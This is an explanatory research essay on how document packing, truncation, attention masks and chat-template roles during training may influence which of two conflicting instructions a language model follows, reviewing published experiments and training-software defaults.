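# Do data packing and truncation decide which instructions a language model obeys?

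## How training text is cut, joined and tagged, and what it means for an instruction to win

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Software picks one piece, appends it and runs the model again until the reply is complete. Chatbots and software agents work this way even when they follow instructions. Their input often combines instructions from the company that deploys the model and the person using it, and a file or web page may add more. These instructions usually agree. When they conflict, a reply can follow only one of them, and which one it follows determines whether a company's policy overrides a user's request or a stray line in a file.

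Researchers have not settled why a model follows one instruction and ignores the other. Some proposed explanations involve how engineers prepare the training text.

### Tokens, attention and training

Language models process text as tokens, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define in *Speech and Language Processing* as words or parts of words. Most English words are one token each, but other languages need more tokens per word. For example, the twelve German words in the title of one of Einstein's papers become 27 tokens. The context window is the number of tokens a model can take in at once.

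Large language models mostly use an architecture called the transformer, whose central mechanism is attention. For each token, attention mixes in information from other tokens, in proportions that the network computes. In the simplified form that Jurafsky and Martin gave in a 2025 draft of the book, the output at position $i$ is

$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the vector that represents token $j$, and the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ are positive and add up to one. The condition $j \le i$ makes the attention causal: a token draws on itself and on earlier tokens, never on later ones. So if a company's instruction comes first and a user's second, the network processes the first with no access to the second, and the second with the first in view. Order is built into the computation, though the formula alone doesn't tell us which instruction should come out ahead.

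Language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. The loss for one prediction is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, and an algorithm adjusts the network to reduce the average loss. Supervised fine-tuning, also called instruction tuning, continues with the same loss on examples of instructions and good responses. Jurafsky and Martin add a last stage, preference alignment, in which the model trains on pairs of replies, one marked as better than the other.

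### Three short documents, two sequences

Pretraining uses sequences of a fixed length, $L$ tokens, but documents vary in length. Filling the gaps with padding tokens wastes computation, so engineers join several documents into one training sequence, which is called packing. The usual method, concatenate-and-cut, joins all documents end to end and cuts every $L$ tokens, even if that splits a document.

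This example uses three short documents, with $L = 8$ and one token per word. They are, in order, a weather notice ("Rain reaches Leeds tonight"), a recipe ("Quantities in grams: flour 500, butter 250") and a headline ("Museum reopens"). An end-of-document marker, which is a reserved token, follows each one.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence 1 | Rain | reaches | Leeds | tonight | (end marker) | Quantities | in | grams |
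| Sequence 2 | flour | 500 | butter | 250 | (end marker) | Museum | reopens | (end marker) |

The cut falls inside the recipe and separates the line that gives the unit from the quantities it applies to. This is truncation, where part of a document falls outside the training sequence that holds the rest. Attention does not cross from one training sequence to another, so when the model trains on "flour 500, butter 250", nothing in its input gives the unit.

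Packing also puts separate documents next to each other. "Quantities" now follows a weather notice, and under plain causal attention the model can draw on that notice when it predicts the recipe's words. The end marker doesn't prevent this, because attention can still reach past it, though the model can learn from the marker that the text before it is probably no longer relevant. Krell, Perez and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Sequence Packing without Cross-contamination*, judged separators insufficient in BERT, an older kind of language model, and cited a small but consistent loss of accuracy that the developers of a related model had measured.

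A document mask does prevent it. The mask sets to zero every attention weight between tokens of different documents in the same sequence. Zhao, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training*, define the difference formally. Put in logarithms, the probability that the model gives to a packed sequence $C$ of $L$ tokens under ordinary causal attention is

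$$\log P(C) = \sum_{t=1}^{L} \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for everything in the sequence before token $x_t$. With a document mask, the model predicts $x_t$ only from the tokens that lie between $s(t)$, the position where the current document starts, and $t$ itself:

$$\log P(C) = \sum_{t=1}^{L} \log P(x_t \mid x_{s(t)}, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

With the mask, the model would predict "grams" in the first sequence above from two earlier tokens instead of seven. Krell and colleagues also restarted the position numbers at each boundary, so "Quantities" would be at position 1 instead of position 6.

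With or without a mask, the cut leaves "500" without a unit. To fix that, engineers have to group the documents differently. In this example, the recipe and its marker fill one sequence exactly, and the other two documents fill the second. *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that does such grouping for billions of documents. Its illustration has five documents of 14, 7, 5, 2 and 3 tokens and sequences of eight tokens. Concatenate-and-cut splits three of the documents, although only the longest exceeds the limit. Truncation and unrelated neighbours are separate problems with separate remedies, so an experiment on one is weak evidence about the other.

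Hugging Face's guide *The Smol Training Playbook* reports that more than 80% of the documents in four datasets of web text, mathematics and code have fewer than 2,000 tokens. A training sequence of about 4,000 tokens will therefore usually hold several unrelated documents. Meta trained Llama 3 with a mask that stops tokens from attending to other documents in the same sequence, and Hugging Face did the same for SmolLM3. However, in 2024 Zhao and colleagues described plain causal attention, which has no such mask, as the standard.

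Many models also have a start token, often written BOS for "beginning of sequence". Depending on the pipeline, it goes at the start of each training sequence or each document. In the example, a start token on every sequence would come directly before "flour", in the middle of the recipe, so the model would partly learn that the text after a start token can begin partway through a document.

### A conversation as a single sequence

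According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a chat model receives a conversation as a single sequence of tokens and continues it, just as a pretrained model continues text. The chat template is the fixed format that turns the conversation into that sequence. It gives each message a role that identifies its sender: system (the developer's or company's standing instructions), user, assistant (the model's own replies) and, in many templates, tool (results from programs the model has called).

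Suppose a company wants replies in JSON, a format of named fields that other programs can read, so its system message is "Answer in JSON". The user writes "Name the capital of Peru", and the assistant replies with a single JSON field, "capital", whose value is "Lima". A template in the style of ChatML, an early format from OpenAI, begins the system message with a special token, the word "system" and a line break, then adds the company's text and a second special token to close the message. It wraps the user's message the same way, with the word "user" in place of "system". For the reply, the template supplies the opening token and the word "assistant", and the model produces the rest, including the closing token.

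| Part of the sequence | Kind of token | Carries training loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Markers that open and close the system and user messages | special | no |
| The role names "system", "user" and "assistant" | ordinary words in a fixed place | no |
| The text of the system and user messages | ordinary | no |
| The marker that opens the reply | special | no |
| The text of the reply | ordinary | yes |
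| The marker that closes the reply | special | yes, since the model must produce it in order to stop |

In the template that Liquid AI documents for its LFM3 models, every message opens with the same special token, followed by a role name and a line break. Only the role name marks whether a message is a company's policy or a user's question. Other templates put the role into the marker itself. Hugging Face shows two models, fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, that mark user messages quite differently. A pretrained network has no built-in concept of a system message, so fine-tuning has to give these markers their meaning.

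A role, which the template assigns, is different from a label. A label is ordinary text that names a source, such as "operator policy", and anyone can type one into any message.

The last column of the table describes loss masking. Fine-tuning uses the pretraining loss but counts only some tokens:

$$\text{loss} = -\,\frac{\sum_t m_t \log P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})}{\sum_t m_t}$$

In pretraining, $m_t$ is 1 for every token. In fine-tuning, it is normally 1 for the assistant's tokens and 0 for the rest. When a conversation has several replies, developers can count every assistant message or only the last, as the RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter explains. Sebastian Raschka says earlier replies should count if they are examples to imitate, but not if they only supply context. The post *When doing supervised fine-tuning on chat data* describes training on the whole transcript,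 including user messages, as by far the most common mistake its author sees in experimental alignment research.

The model still uses masked tokens to predict the reply, so it learns about a system message to the extent that the message helps to predict what the assistant wrote. This limits how fine-tuning on example conversations can teach a model whom to obey. If two instructions in an example conflict and the reply follows one of them, the loss trains the model to follow that one. If no example contains a conflict, the loss doesn't directly train the model to resolve one, and its behaviour in a conflict must generalise from something else.

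Developers can also pack data at this stage. According to the RLHF Book, the developers of OLMo 2 did not fill their fine-tuning sequences, while the developers of its successor, Olmo 3, packed several examples into each. Hugging Face's documentation on packing warns that, for some types of model, the underlying routines treat a whole batch as one sequence if the information marking the boundaries between examples is missing, without raising an error. A developer could therefore believe that training kept conversations apart when it didn't.

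### JSON or prose?

Precedence means which of two instructions a model follows when it cannot follow both. For example, the user's message might change to "Name the capital of Peru in a sentence of plain prose" while the system message still asks for JSON. The system's instruction wins if the reply is a bare JSON field, and the user's wins if the reply is "The capital of Peru is Lima". "Be brief" and "be polite" make a poor test of precedence because a good reply follows both.

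A model might also print the JSON and then add a sentence, or ask which format to use. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) counts a reply as "decided" only if it clearly chose an option that one of the sources asked for, and computes win rates over decided replies alone. Suppose the system asks for JSON and a model gives 60 replies in prose, 20 in JSON and 20 that mix the two. The system's instruction then wins 25% of decided replies but only 20% of all replies. Two studies that treat undecided replies differently can therefore report different win rates for identical behaviour.

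One of their trials gives a model five conflicting instructions, each specifying a different way to capitalise field names. Two are in the system message, one comes from the user, one is in a tool result and the last is a saved note. Qwen3-8B, an open model, followed the one in the tool result, which was neither first nor last. A single reply proves little, but it shows that the system message does not always win.

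Suppose the user's request for prose wins nine times out of ten in the two-way conflict. That win rate alone isn't enough to show that the model ranks users above system messages, because the user's request differs from the system's in three ways. It comes later, it has the user role, and it reads like a plain request, whereas real system messages tend to read like policy and may be labelled as policy. The same result would come from a model that always follows the latest instruction, one that favours the user role wherever it appears, or one that ignores roles and prefers direct requests to anything headed "operator policy".

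Changing one property at a time can show whether a model goes by order, role or wording. If the system message comes after the user's, only the model that follows the latest instruction switches to JSON. If the JSON line is sent as a user message, still first and still labelled, the model that goes by role can no longer choose between the instructions. The model that goes by wording can't choose if the label is removed and the policy is rephrased as a plain request. Laddha and colleagues built experiments on this principle, keeping each instruction's text fixed while they changed how it reached the model. Templates don't always allow such changes. The Qwen 3.5 template rejects any system message that is not first, so the system role can't be separated from the first position in that family when the template is used as designed.

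Four competing explanations could account for the results of such tests. The first is data layout. Truncation can separate a document's opening from the text it governs, and packing can put unrelated text in front of a document, so a model may learn from this how much to rely on earlier text. The second is deliberate training, in which developers rank the roles, usually with system above user, and train the model to follow that ranking. The third is learned wording. Ordinary text is full of rules, orders and requests, and of people responding to them, so a model may learn which phrasings carry authority before it sees a chat template. The fourth is architecture. Causal attention treats early and late tokens differently by design, and trained models often direct a large share of attention to the first token whatever it is, which could favour some positions regardless of what the instructions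 contain.

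## The case that pretraining layout decides: cut documents and unrelated neighbours

Text that governs other text usually comes before it. A contract defines "the Supplier" before it lists what the Supplier owes, and an exam paper puts "answer two questions" above the questions. System messages also put the rule before the material it applies to.

When concatenate-and-cut splits a document, only the part after the cut loses context, because the model predicts each word from the text before it. The model then has to guess from the words nearby, as it did when the recipe's quantities lost their unit. Ding and colleagues call the missing text "grounding context" and argue that a model trained on many such fragments becomes more likely to ignore grounding context even when a prompt supplies it.

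When documents are packed without a document mask, training also pushes the model to give unrelated neighbours little weight, because that improves its predictions. Together, the two effects seem to favour relying on recent text and discounting distant text. The system message is the most distant text in a conversation. If the habit carries over, a user's request for prose should tend to override a company's earlier request for JSON because of a choice engineers made to save computation.

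### A rule that counts as one vote

Ding and colleagues support the first half of this argument with a toy model. The first token of each sequence is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and each later token copies it with probability $p > 1/2$ and otherwise takes the opposite value. The first token therefore acts as a rule for the rest. Model A trains on whole sequences. Model B trains on sequences cut after the first token, with the two pieces kept separate. Both models have unlimited training data.

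Suppose $p = 0.9$ and both models receive the sequence 0, 1, 1. Model A has learned that only the first token matters, so it gives the next token a 90% chance of being 0. Model B has never seen a first token together with its successors, so it treats all three tokens as copies of some hidden original $H$. By Bayes' rule, the chance that this original was 0 is

$$P(H=0 \mid 0,1,1) = \frac{p(1-p)^2}{p(1-p)^2 + p^2(1-p)} = 1-p = 0.1$$

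and its prediction for the next token is

$$P(\text{next}=0) = 0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.18$$

Model B treats the rule, which comes first in its input, as one vote out of three, so it follows the majority. Its expected loss is higher than model A's at every position, but the gap shrinks towards zero as the sequence grows, because model B can infer the rule from the later copies. The gap shrinks more slowly when $p$ is low, because each copy then carries less information about the original.

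In the toy model, model B is never trained on a whole sequence. Real pretraining includes plenty of whole documents, and a language model can often infer from the text whether it has been given a real beginning. With enough whole and cut documents, a good predictor could learn to follow the rule when it is present and guess when it isn't. So it matters a great deal how often documents are cut.

### How often a cut removes the opening

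Suppose cuts fall every $L$ tokens, at a random offset from the start of a document. A document of $n \le L$ tokens has $n-1$ gaps between tokens where a cut could land, so a cut splits it with probability $(n-1)/L$. Each gap is equally likely, so on average half of a split document's tokens come after the cut, where they can't attend to the first token. The expected share of tokens without access to the first token is therefore $(n-1)/(2L)$.

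The same reasoning applies to any two tokens in a document. If they are $d$ positions apart, a cut separates them with probability $d/L$.

| Sequence length $L$ | Chance that a cut splits a 1,000-token document | Average share of its tokens that can't see the opening | Chance of losing a word 50 tokens back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 48.8% | 24.4% | 2.4% |
| 8,192 | 12.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% |
| 16,384 | 6.1% | 3.0% | 0.3% |

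The last column best supports a link between pretraining layout and which instructions take precedence. A rule 1,000 tokens back is missing twenty times as often as a rule 50 tokens back, whatever the sequence length. If a long system message comes first and a short user message last, pretraining has given the model far more reliable practice with rules at the user message's distance than at the system message's. But both rules are missing less often in longer sequences, and at 16,384 tokens the distant rule is present about 94% of the time.

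Real collections contain many documents shorter than 1,000 tokens. RefinedWeb, the web dataset that Ding and colleagues used, has roughly a billion documents and fills about 260 million sequences of 2,048 tokens or 65 million of 8,192. That is about one cut for every four documents at the shorter length and one for every fifteen at the longer. Since a long document can be cut several times, the share of documents that lose their opening is even lower.

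Losing a document's opening also does little harm if the opening no longer helps predict the remaining text. Freeburg (2026), in *The Announcement Carries the Cue*, deleted the chapter headings from *Moby-Dick* and measured how much harder the prose became for a small pretrained model to predict. The extra loss was 0.0335 nats per byte (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural) over the first 16 tokens after a deleted heading. It fell to 0.0030 between 65 and 256 tokens and was indistinguishable from zero beyond 1,024. A second book gave the same limit of about a thousand tokens. At $L = 8{,}192$, a cut separates a heading from a word 256 tokens later only 3% of the time, so cuts rarely remove a heading while it still helps much. But a heading governs the text after it only weakly, whereas an instruction such as "Quantities in grams" applies to the last line of a recipe as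 much as to the first.

### Packing that leaves documents whole

Best-fit packing, Ding and colleagues' method for grouping documents, first splits any document longer than $L$ tokens into pieces of at most $L$ tokens. It then sorts all the pieces from longest to shortest and puts each one into the fullest sequence that still has room for it, starting a new sequence if none does.

In an example with eight-token sequences and five documents of 14, 7, 5, 2 and 3 tokens, best-fit packing splits the 14-token document into pieces of 8 and 6 tokens. The pieces of 8, 7, 6 and 5 tokens each start a sequence. The 3-token document is then added to the sequence with the 5-token document, and the 2-token document to the one with the 6-token piece. The result is four sequences, the same number as concatenation needs, with one padding token and only the 14-token document split. On RefinedWeb at 2,048 tokens,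 best-fit packing produced 6,253 more sequences than concatenation, out of 260 million. Packing a billion documents took about three hours on a single processor thread.

The team then pretrained matched models from scratch, some on concatenated text and some on best-fit sequences. The text models had 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and were trained on sequences of 2,048 or 8,192 tokens. The code models had 7 billion parameters and were trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens. Across 22 tasks, best-fit packing never did significantly worse than concatenation.

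In two of the tasks, the prompt conflicts with what the model remembers. NQ-Swap supplies a passage in which a false name has replaced the true answer to a question, and the model should answer from the passage. MemoTrap gives an instruction that conflicts with a memorised phrase. An example would be a request to end "too many cooks spoil the" with "carpet". With 2,048-token sequences, accuracy rose from 45.62% to 51.03% on NQ-Swap and from 35.58% to 41.56% on MemoTrap. The MemoTrap gain is the 16.8% relative improvement in the paper's abstract, though the model still failed more than half the time on that task.

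Code gave the clearest evidence for the mechanism. A cut often puts a variable's definition in one sequence and its use in the next, so the model trains on code that uses undefined names. Ding and colleagues used a program-analysis tool to check generated programs for this error. When fewer training documents were cut, the share of programs with an undefined name fell from 9.52% to 3.97% on one benchmark and from 5.10% to 2.41% on another.

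These comparisons change two things at once, because the concatenated models could attend across documents and the best-fit models had a document mask. For 2,048-token text models, the team trained a third version that separates the two:

| Layout | Context following | Reading comprehension | Common sense and general knowledge | Summarisation (ROUGE-2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenate-and-cut, no mask | 40.60% | 46.71% | 64.38% | 12.16 |
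| Concatenate-and-cut, with mask | 42.41% | 47.92% | 64.77% | 11.79 |
| Best-fit packing, with mask | 46.30% | 48.92% | 64.84% | 13.14 |

The context-following score is the average of the NQ-Swap and MemoTrap scores, and ROUGE-2 scores a summary by the word pairs it shares with a reference. The mask accounts for 1.81 of the 5.70 points gained in context following, and keeping documents whole accounts for the other 3.89. Scores on questions that a model answers from memory barely changed. This fits the theory, because a cut removes context from one training example, while common facts recur in many others.

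Lengthening sequences from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens means a quarter as many cuts, but the gain in context following fell only by half, to 2.8 points. One possible reason is that a longer sequence without a mask holds more unrelated documents.

Another result, on summary length, looks more like obedience. The summarisation prompts included an instruction to write three sentences. The concatenated model wrote 4.89 on average and the best-fit model wrote 3.13. With the longer sequences, the averages were 3.72 and 3.23. However, each prompt also contained five worked examples, and a model could have copied the length from those. On a second dataset, where the summary should be one sentence, both kinds of model wrote about one.

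### Neighbours, related and unrelated

Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of unrelated neighbours. They pretrained models of 1.3 billion parameters on the same 150 billion tokens and changed which documents shared a sequence. Some models got random neighbours, while others got neighbours from the same source, such as Wikipedia or GitHub, or similar ones picked by a keyword search. A last group had a document mask. On six tests that supply the relevant passages, the mask raised average accuracy over random neighbours from 30.31% to 32.49% with 2,048-token sequences, and from 29.60% to 33.18% with 8,192. The benefit was larger with the longer sequences, which cut fewer documents but mix more of them. This fits the guess about Ding and colleagues' longer sequences.

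In one of their tests, the researchers put 30 documents in the prompt and varied the position of the only one that contained the answer. Models trained with a mask or with similar neighbours tended to beat the others when that document was near the beginning or in the middle. This is the best evidence for the layout case, and it suggests that layout can change how well a model uses early text in particular.

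Another measurement by Zhao and colleagues counts against the idea that packing trains models to ignore whatever precedes a boundary. They joined two random documents with an end marker between them and measured the model's attention as it processed the second. In models trained without a mask, 45% to 52% of attention still went to the first document, even 256 tokens after the boundary. The usual pull of the first token may account for some of that, but it less easily explains the difference between models. Models trained with random neighbours attended to the unrelated document more than models trained with similar neighbours did. They should have attended to it least if random neighbours had trained them to discount earlier text in general. They seem to lack skill at telling relevant text from irrelevant text, which is a different failing from preferring whatever came last.

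An end marker between documents may be enough in other designs. *UltraLLaDA* (2025) extended the context of a diffusion language model, which fills in blanked-out tokens in no fixed order and can attend in both directions. The end marker greatly reduced interference between documents, even without an attention mask.

Neighbouring documents can also help a model. In *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities*, Prato, Sodhani and colleagues (2025) continued pretraining open chat models on Wikipedia articles, then fine-tuned them to answer, from memory, questions that need facts from more than one article. On one question set, Google's small Gemma 2 2B model scored 58.64% after training with one article per sequence, 64.63% with four and 57.73% with ten. Most of the advantage depended on attention between articles. With two articles per sequence and a larger batch,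 the model scored 65.74% when this attention was allowed and 60.29% when a mask blocked it, compared with 60.07% for no packing.

The articles in a sequence came from a list compiled for a single question, so they were usually on related subjects, and the grouping changed on every pass through the data. When the same articles stayed together in the same order on every pass, accuracy fell to 56.95%, below the score without packing. Whether attention across documents does harm therefore depends on which documents are packed together and how often the grouping changes. These results are weak evidence about obeying a prompt, however, because the prompt contained only the question.

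### Two instructions in the same prompt

Layout clearly affects how well a model uses its context. Precedence is a further step, because in a conflict both instructions are part of the context. Suppose each instruction has some strength, $s_1$ for the earlier and $s_2$ for the later, and that

$$\log \frac{P(\text{follow the earlier})}{P(\text{follow the later})} = s_1 - s_2$$

A model that uses its context better may have a higher $s_1$ and a higher $s_2$. If both rise by the same amount, the win rate doesn't change. The case for layout holds only if cutting off the openings of documents lowers $s_1$ more than $s_2$. NQ-Swap and MemoTrap can't show this, because each tests a single piece of context against the model's memory.

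Such scores can also rise because the model's memory of facts is weaker. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that a Llama model followed the context 84.6% of the time when its own knowledge of a fact was uncertain and 53.8% when it was firm. Weaker memory is unlikely to explain Ding and colleagues' gains, since their best-fit models did as well as the others on questions answered from memory. But the same work points to a complication for precedence, since models given two conflicting passages favour the one that agrees with what they have already learned. If instructions work similarly, a request for ordinary prose may beat a request for JSON in either position because the model would have written prose anyway. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) similarly separates the ability to perform a task from the ability to change one's response when an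 instruction goes against habit.

Distance is still the most plausible link between cut documents and which instructions a model obeys. Cuts remove distant rules from the model's context much more often than nearby ones, and some evidence suggests that models adapt to the kind of retrieval they need during training. In *Lost in the Middle* (2025), the advantage of recent items matched the demand for short-term retrieval in the training data. But pretraining doesn't make early text hard to retrieve in general. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) follows OLMo-2-7B, an open model, through pretraining and finds that it learns to look up facts in a prompt by their order of mention, and that the first-mentioned fact is the easiest to retrieve. The experiments used lists and short paragraphs and did not vary packing, and a model that easily retrieves an early fact may not obey an early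 instruction over a conflicting later one. Still, if cut documents had taught the model to strongly neglect openings, these experiments should have shown it.

### What later training and newer recipes leave of the effect

Ding and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues tested models that had only been pretrained. One objection to the layout case is that later chat training, which uses role markers and many examples of replies that obey a system message, may override the effects of cutting documents.

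Pretraining effects can persist through fine-tuning. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) studied a set of cognitive biases, or systematic errors in reasoning and decisions, and concluded that pretraining caused them more than the fine-tuning data or chance variation between training runs did. The differences Prato and colleagues found also survived fine-tuning, since they were measured after it. Neither result establishes whether an effect on instruction precedence would persist. The fine-tuning in Prato and colleagues' study taught question answering and did not train the model to undo the effect of packing, whereas examples in which the system message wins a conflict would directly counter a tendency to follow the latest instruction. Layout probably matters most when chat training contains few such examples.

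Many recent models are also less exposed to cut documents and unrelated neighbours during pretraining. JetBrains trained the coding model in *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) with best-fit packing and 8,192-token sequences. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes keeping concatenate-and-cut but using 16K-token sequences, a document mask and cut points that move on every pass, so that a long document doesn't always break in the same place. *FlashCP* (2026) describes packing with a mask as widely adopted for large-scale training on long contexts. *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language* (2026) reports that the team's training software would have split documents at random and left sequences without a start token, so the team divided long documents at sentence, paragraph or section boundaries beforehand.

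Adoption of best-fit packing and document masks is uneven. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports substantially better long-context scores with best-fit packing and adds a document mask, but only for the stage that extends the context window. According to Freeburg, the released training scripts for the main stages use 8,192-token sequences and no mask. It is also unclear how much the mask matters at ordinary lengths. *KORMo* (2025), on a Korean open model, reports average scores of 44.48% with a mask and 43.38% without. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), in a passage Freeburg quotes, reports that the mask had "limited impact" in standard pretraining.

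No published pretraining experiment appears to vary packing or truncation and then measure which of two conflicting instructions the resulting models follow. *SkyLadder* (2025) trained models from scratch with windows from 512 to 16,384 tokens and studied how packing interacts with window length, but evaluated them on prediction loss and standard benchmarks. The packing and start-token experiments in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) measured attention to the first token. Laddha and colleagues tested conflicting instructions, but on models that had already been pretrained. Comparing finished models with different packing recipes wouldn't isolate the effect of packing, because those models also differ in data, size and chat training.

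## The same case in fine-tuning: conversations that lose their system message

Fine-tuning examples often open with the system message, so cutting off the opening can affect obedience much more directly than in pretraining, where the cut removes whatever text happens to begin the document. Fine-tuning is also where the model learns what the role markers mean. If data layout affects which instructions take precedence at any stage of training, it should do so in fine-tuning.

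### A 5,000-token conversation

Suppose a training conversation has 5,000 tokens and the length limit is 4,096, so the training software has to discard 904 tokens. The first 300 tokens are a system message that asks for JSON, and every reply complies. Near the end the user asks for plain prose, but the final reply, which is in the last 904 tokens, still uses JSON.

If truncation keeps the end of the conversation, it drops the whole system message and the next 604 tokens. The model then trains on JSON replies without seeing the request for JSON. It can learn to produce JSON by default or to copy the format of the earlier replies that remain in its input. If some system messages in the dataset ask for JSON and others ask for French, only copying works in general. The final exchange is worse to train on, because the assistant turns down a user's request for no visible reason. Keeping the end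 therefore trains the model to continue the conversation's existing pattern, which looks like obeying the system message until one reply goes wrong and the model copies the mistake.

If the software keeps the start of the conversation, the system message stays in context for every remaining reply. The model gets sound practice at obeying it, but only over distances of up to about 3,800 tokens, and truncation removes the one exchange in which the user objected. The earlier replies still train the model if the loss mask includes every assistant reply. If the mask includes only the final reply, and the software marks that reply before truncating, the example trains nothing.

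A third option is to discard conversations that don't fit. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report*, JetBrains packed its fine-tuning data into sequences of 131,072 tokens and dropped samples that would not fit cleanly. This leaves no fragments, and at that length it probably discards little data. At a limit of 4,096 tokens, the same rule would remove every conversation in which the model has to follow a system message from more than 4,096 tokens earlier.

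Concatenate-and-cut separates replies from the system message more often. By the same $d/L$ rule as in pretraining, a reply 1,000 tokens after the system message loses it 24% of the time at a limit of 4,096 tokens, but less than 1% of the time at 131,072. The final reply in the example ends 4,700 tokens after the system message, so its end always loses the message at the shorter limit and loses it 3.6% of the time at the longer one.

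### What the software does by default

TRL, Hugging Face's library for training language models, offers several of these choices. With the limit set to 4,096, version 1.12.0 would treat the example conversation as follows.

| Setting | What happens to the 5,000 tokens | Can training text begin mid-conversation? |
|---|---|---|
| No packing, "keep_start" (default) | The first 4,096 stay | no |
| No packing, "keep_end" (deprecated) | The last 4,096 stay | yes |
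| Packing with "bfd" | The first 4,096 stay | no |
| Packing with "bfd_split" | Pieces of 4,096 and 904 go into separate places | yes |
| Packing with "wrapped" | The conversation joins one long stream, cut every 4,096 | yes |

Packing is off by default, and when a developer turns it on, the default strategy is "bfd", a form of best-fit packing. Hugging Face plans to remove "keep_end" in version 2.0. The default settings therefore protect the system message, but they can cut much of the conversation. The default limit is 1,024 tokens, so the example would shrink to its system message and the 724 tokens after it. A system message longer than the limit would leave no room for a reply. The option to train only on assistant messages is also off by default, so on ordinary conversational data the model learns to predict system and user messages as well.

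Older models may have had less protection. Up to version 0.18, TRL packed data with the method it now calls "wrapped". Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* warns that this method breaks the continuity of a large fraction of a dataset and hurts performance. Some developers still use a similar method. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) describes joining all the instruction examples into one corpus and sampling 8,192-token sequences from it, which can begin partway through an example. By contrast, *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes packing conversations into 131,072-token sequences while preserving conversation boundaries.

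### Whole conversations against cut ones

The largest published comparison is *Packing Analysis*, by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024). They fine-tuned Llama 3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on four datasets of 69,000 to 1.2 million conversations, with sequences limited to 4,096 tokens. One set of models trained on padded sequences, each holding one conversation. A second set trained on data prepared by concatenate-and-cut, which the paper calls "random packing". A third used "greedy packing", which sorted the conversations by length and put whole ones together until a sequence was full.

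Their most relevant test is IFEval, which has about 500 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. The scores are percentages.

| Model and training data | Padding | Random packing | Greedy packing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, 69,000 conversations | 56.01 | 51.57 | 57.12 |
| 8B, 326,000 | 41.77 | 42.51 | 46.40 |
| 8B, 652,000 | 51.36 | 50.28 | 52.68 |
| 8B, 1.2 million | 48.39 | 49.54 | 51.57 |
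| 70B, 69,000 conversations | 51.76 | 61.00 | 64.33 |
| 70B, 326,000 | 47.32 | 47.29 | 53.05 |
| 70B, 652,000 | 52.19 | 52.43 | 53.60 |
| 70B, 1.2 million | 54.33 | 55.90 | 56.82 |

Greedy packing beat random packing in all eight comparisons, by 3.1 points on average. With 500 prompts, chance could easily produce a two-point gap in one comparison, but eight gaps in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance, even though all eight comparisons used the same prompts.

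The comparison with padding is harder to interpret. A packed sequence holds several conversations, so the network gets fewer updates, each averaged over more conversations. On the smallest dataset, the 70B model took 2,943 updates with padding and 741 with greedy packing, at the same learning rate. Its gain of 12.6 points may come as much from this difference in updates as from anything it learned from neighbouring conversations. Random and greedy packing needed similar numbers of updates on the three larger datasets, so comparing them gives better evidence about the effect of cutting conversations.

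Wang and colleagues suggest that whole conversations help a model learn when to use earlier context. A simpler possible explanation is that random packing sometimes leaves an instruction at the end of one sequence and its answer at the start of the next, and training on answers without their instructions could teach the model to rely less on instructions. Either way, each IFEval prompt is a single request with no conflicting instruction. The study's chat template marks only user and assistant messages, so the results don't show what happens to system messages in particular.

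The same study also offers evidence on whether packing unrelated texts together teaches a model to ignore earlier text. The team fine-tuned the 8B model on 200,000 conversations of one question and one answer each. With packing, the model did much worse than with padding on a mathematics test whose prompts include four worked examples. Making 2.5% to 5% of the conversations multi-turn was enough to restore the score. Training on another single-turn dataset, which the team considered high quality, produced no drop. The habit of ignoring earlier text seems real but easy to prevent. Ordinary chat data often contains far more than 5% multi-turn conversations, so this habit is unlikely to explain how a mainstream chatbot treats its system message.

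### Several system messages in one sequence

Packing can also put several system messages into one sequence. Without a mask separating the conversations, the model processes a company's policy and an exchange under it, followed by a different policy and its exchange. The correct reply always obeys the nearest system message. This might teach the model to let a later system message replace an earlier one, which is reasonable, but it might instead teach the model an unreasonable preference for whatever instruction is nearest.

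Xu, Wu and colleagues (2024) deliberately packed data of this kind in *Mixture-of-Instructions*. They gave each type of task its own system prompt: "You are a helpful assistant" for chat, "You are a programmer" for code, and others for mathematics and tool use. They fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen-7B-chat with three kinds of attention. In the middle option, examples were grouped in fours, one from each task, and could attend to others in their group but not to other groups.

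| Attention between packed examples | Code (HumanEval) | Code (MBPP) | Maths (GSM8K) | Tool use (T-Eval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 57.9% | 61.8% | 75.4% | 64.3% |
| Mask around each group of four | 60.4% | 61.0% | 74.5% | 68.2% |
| Mask around each example | 60.3% | 54.8% | 69.4% | 69.5% |

Full isolation improved tool use but lowered the mathematics score by six points, so attention across examples is not purely harmful. These are all tests of ability, but one further result bears on what system prompts do. A model trained only on code scored 56.1% on HumanEval under the default prompt and 60.4% under "You are a programmer", while the mixed model scored 60.4% under the default prompt. Xu and colleagues count this as a success because skills tied to one system prompt became available under another. Similar leakage could be a fault for a company that relies on its system message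 to restrict a model, although these experiments did not test restrictions.

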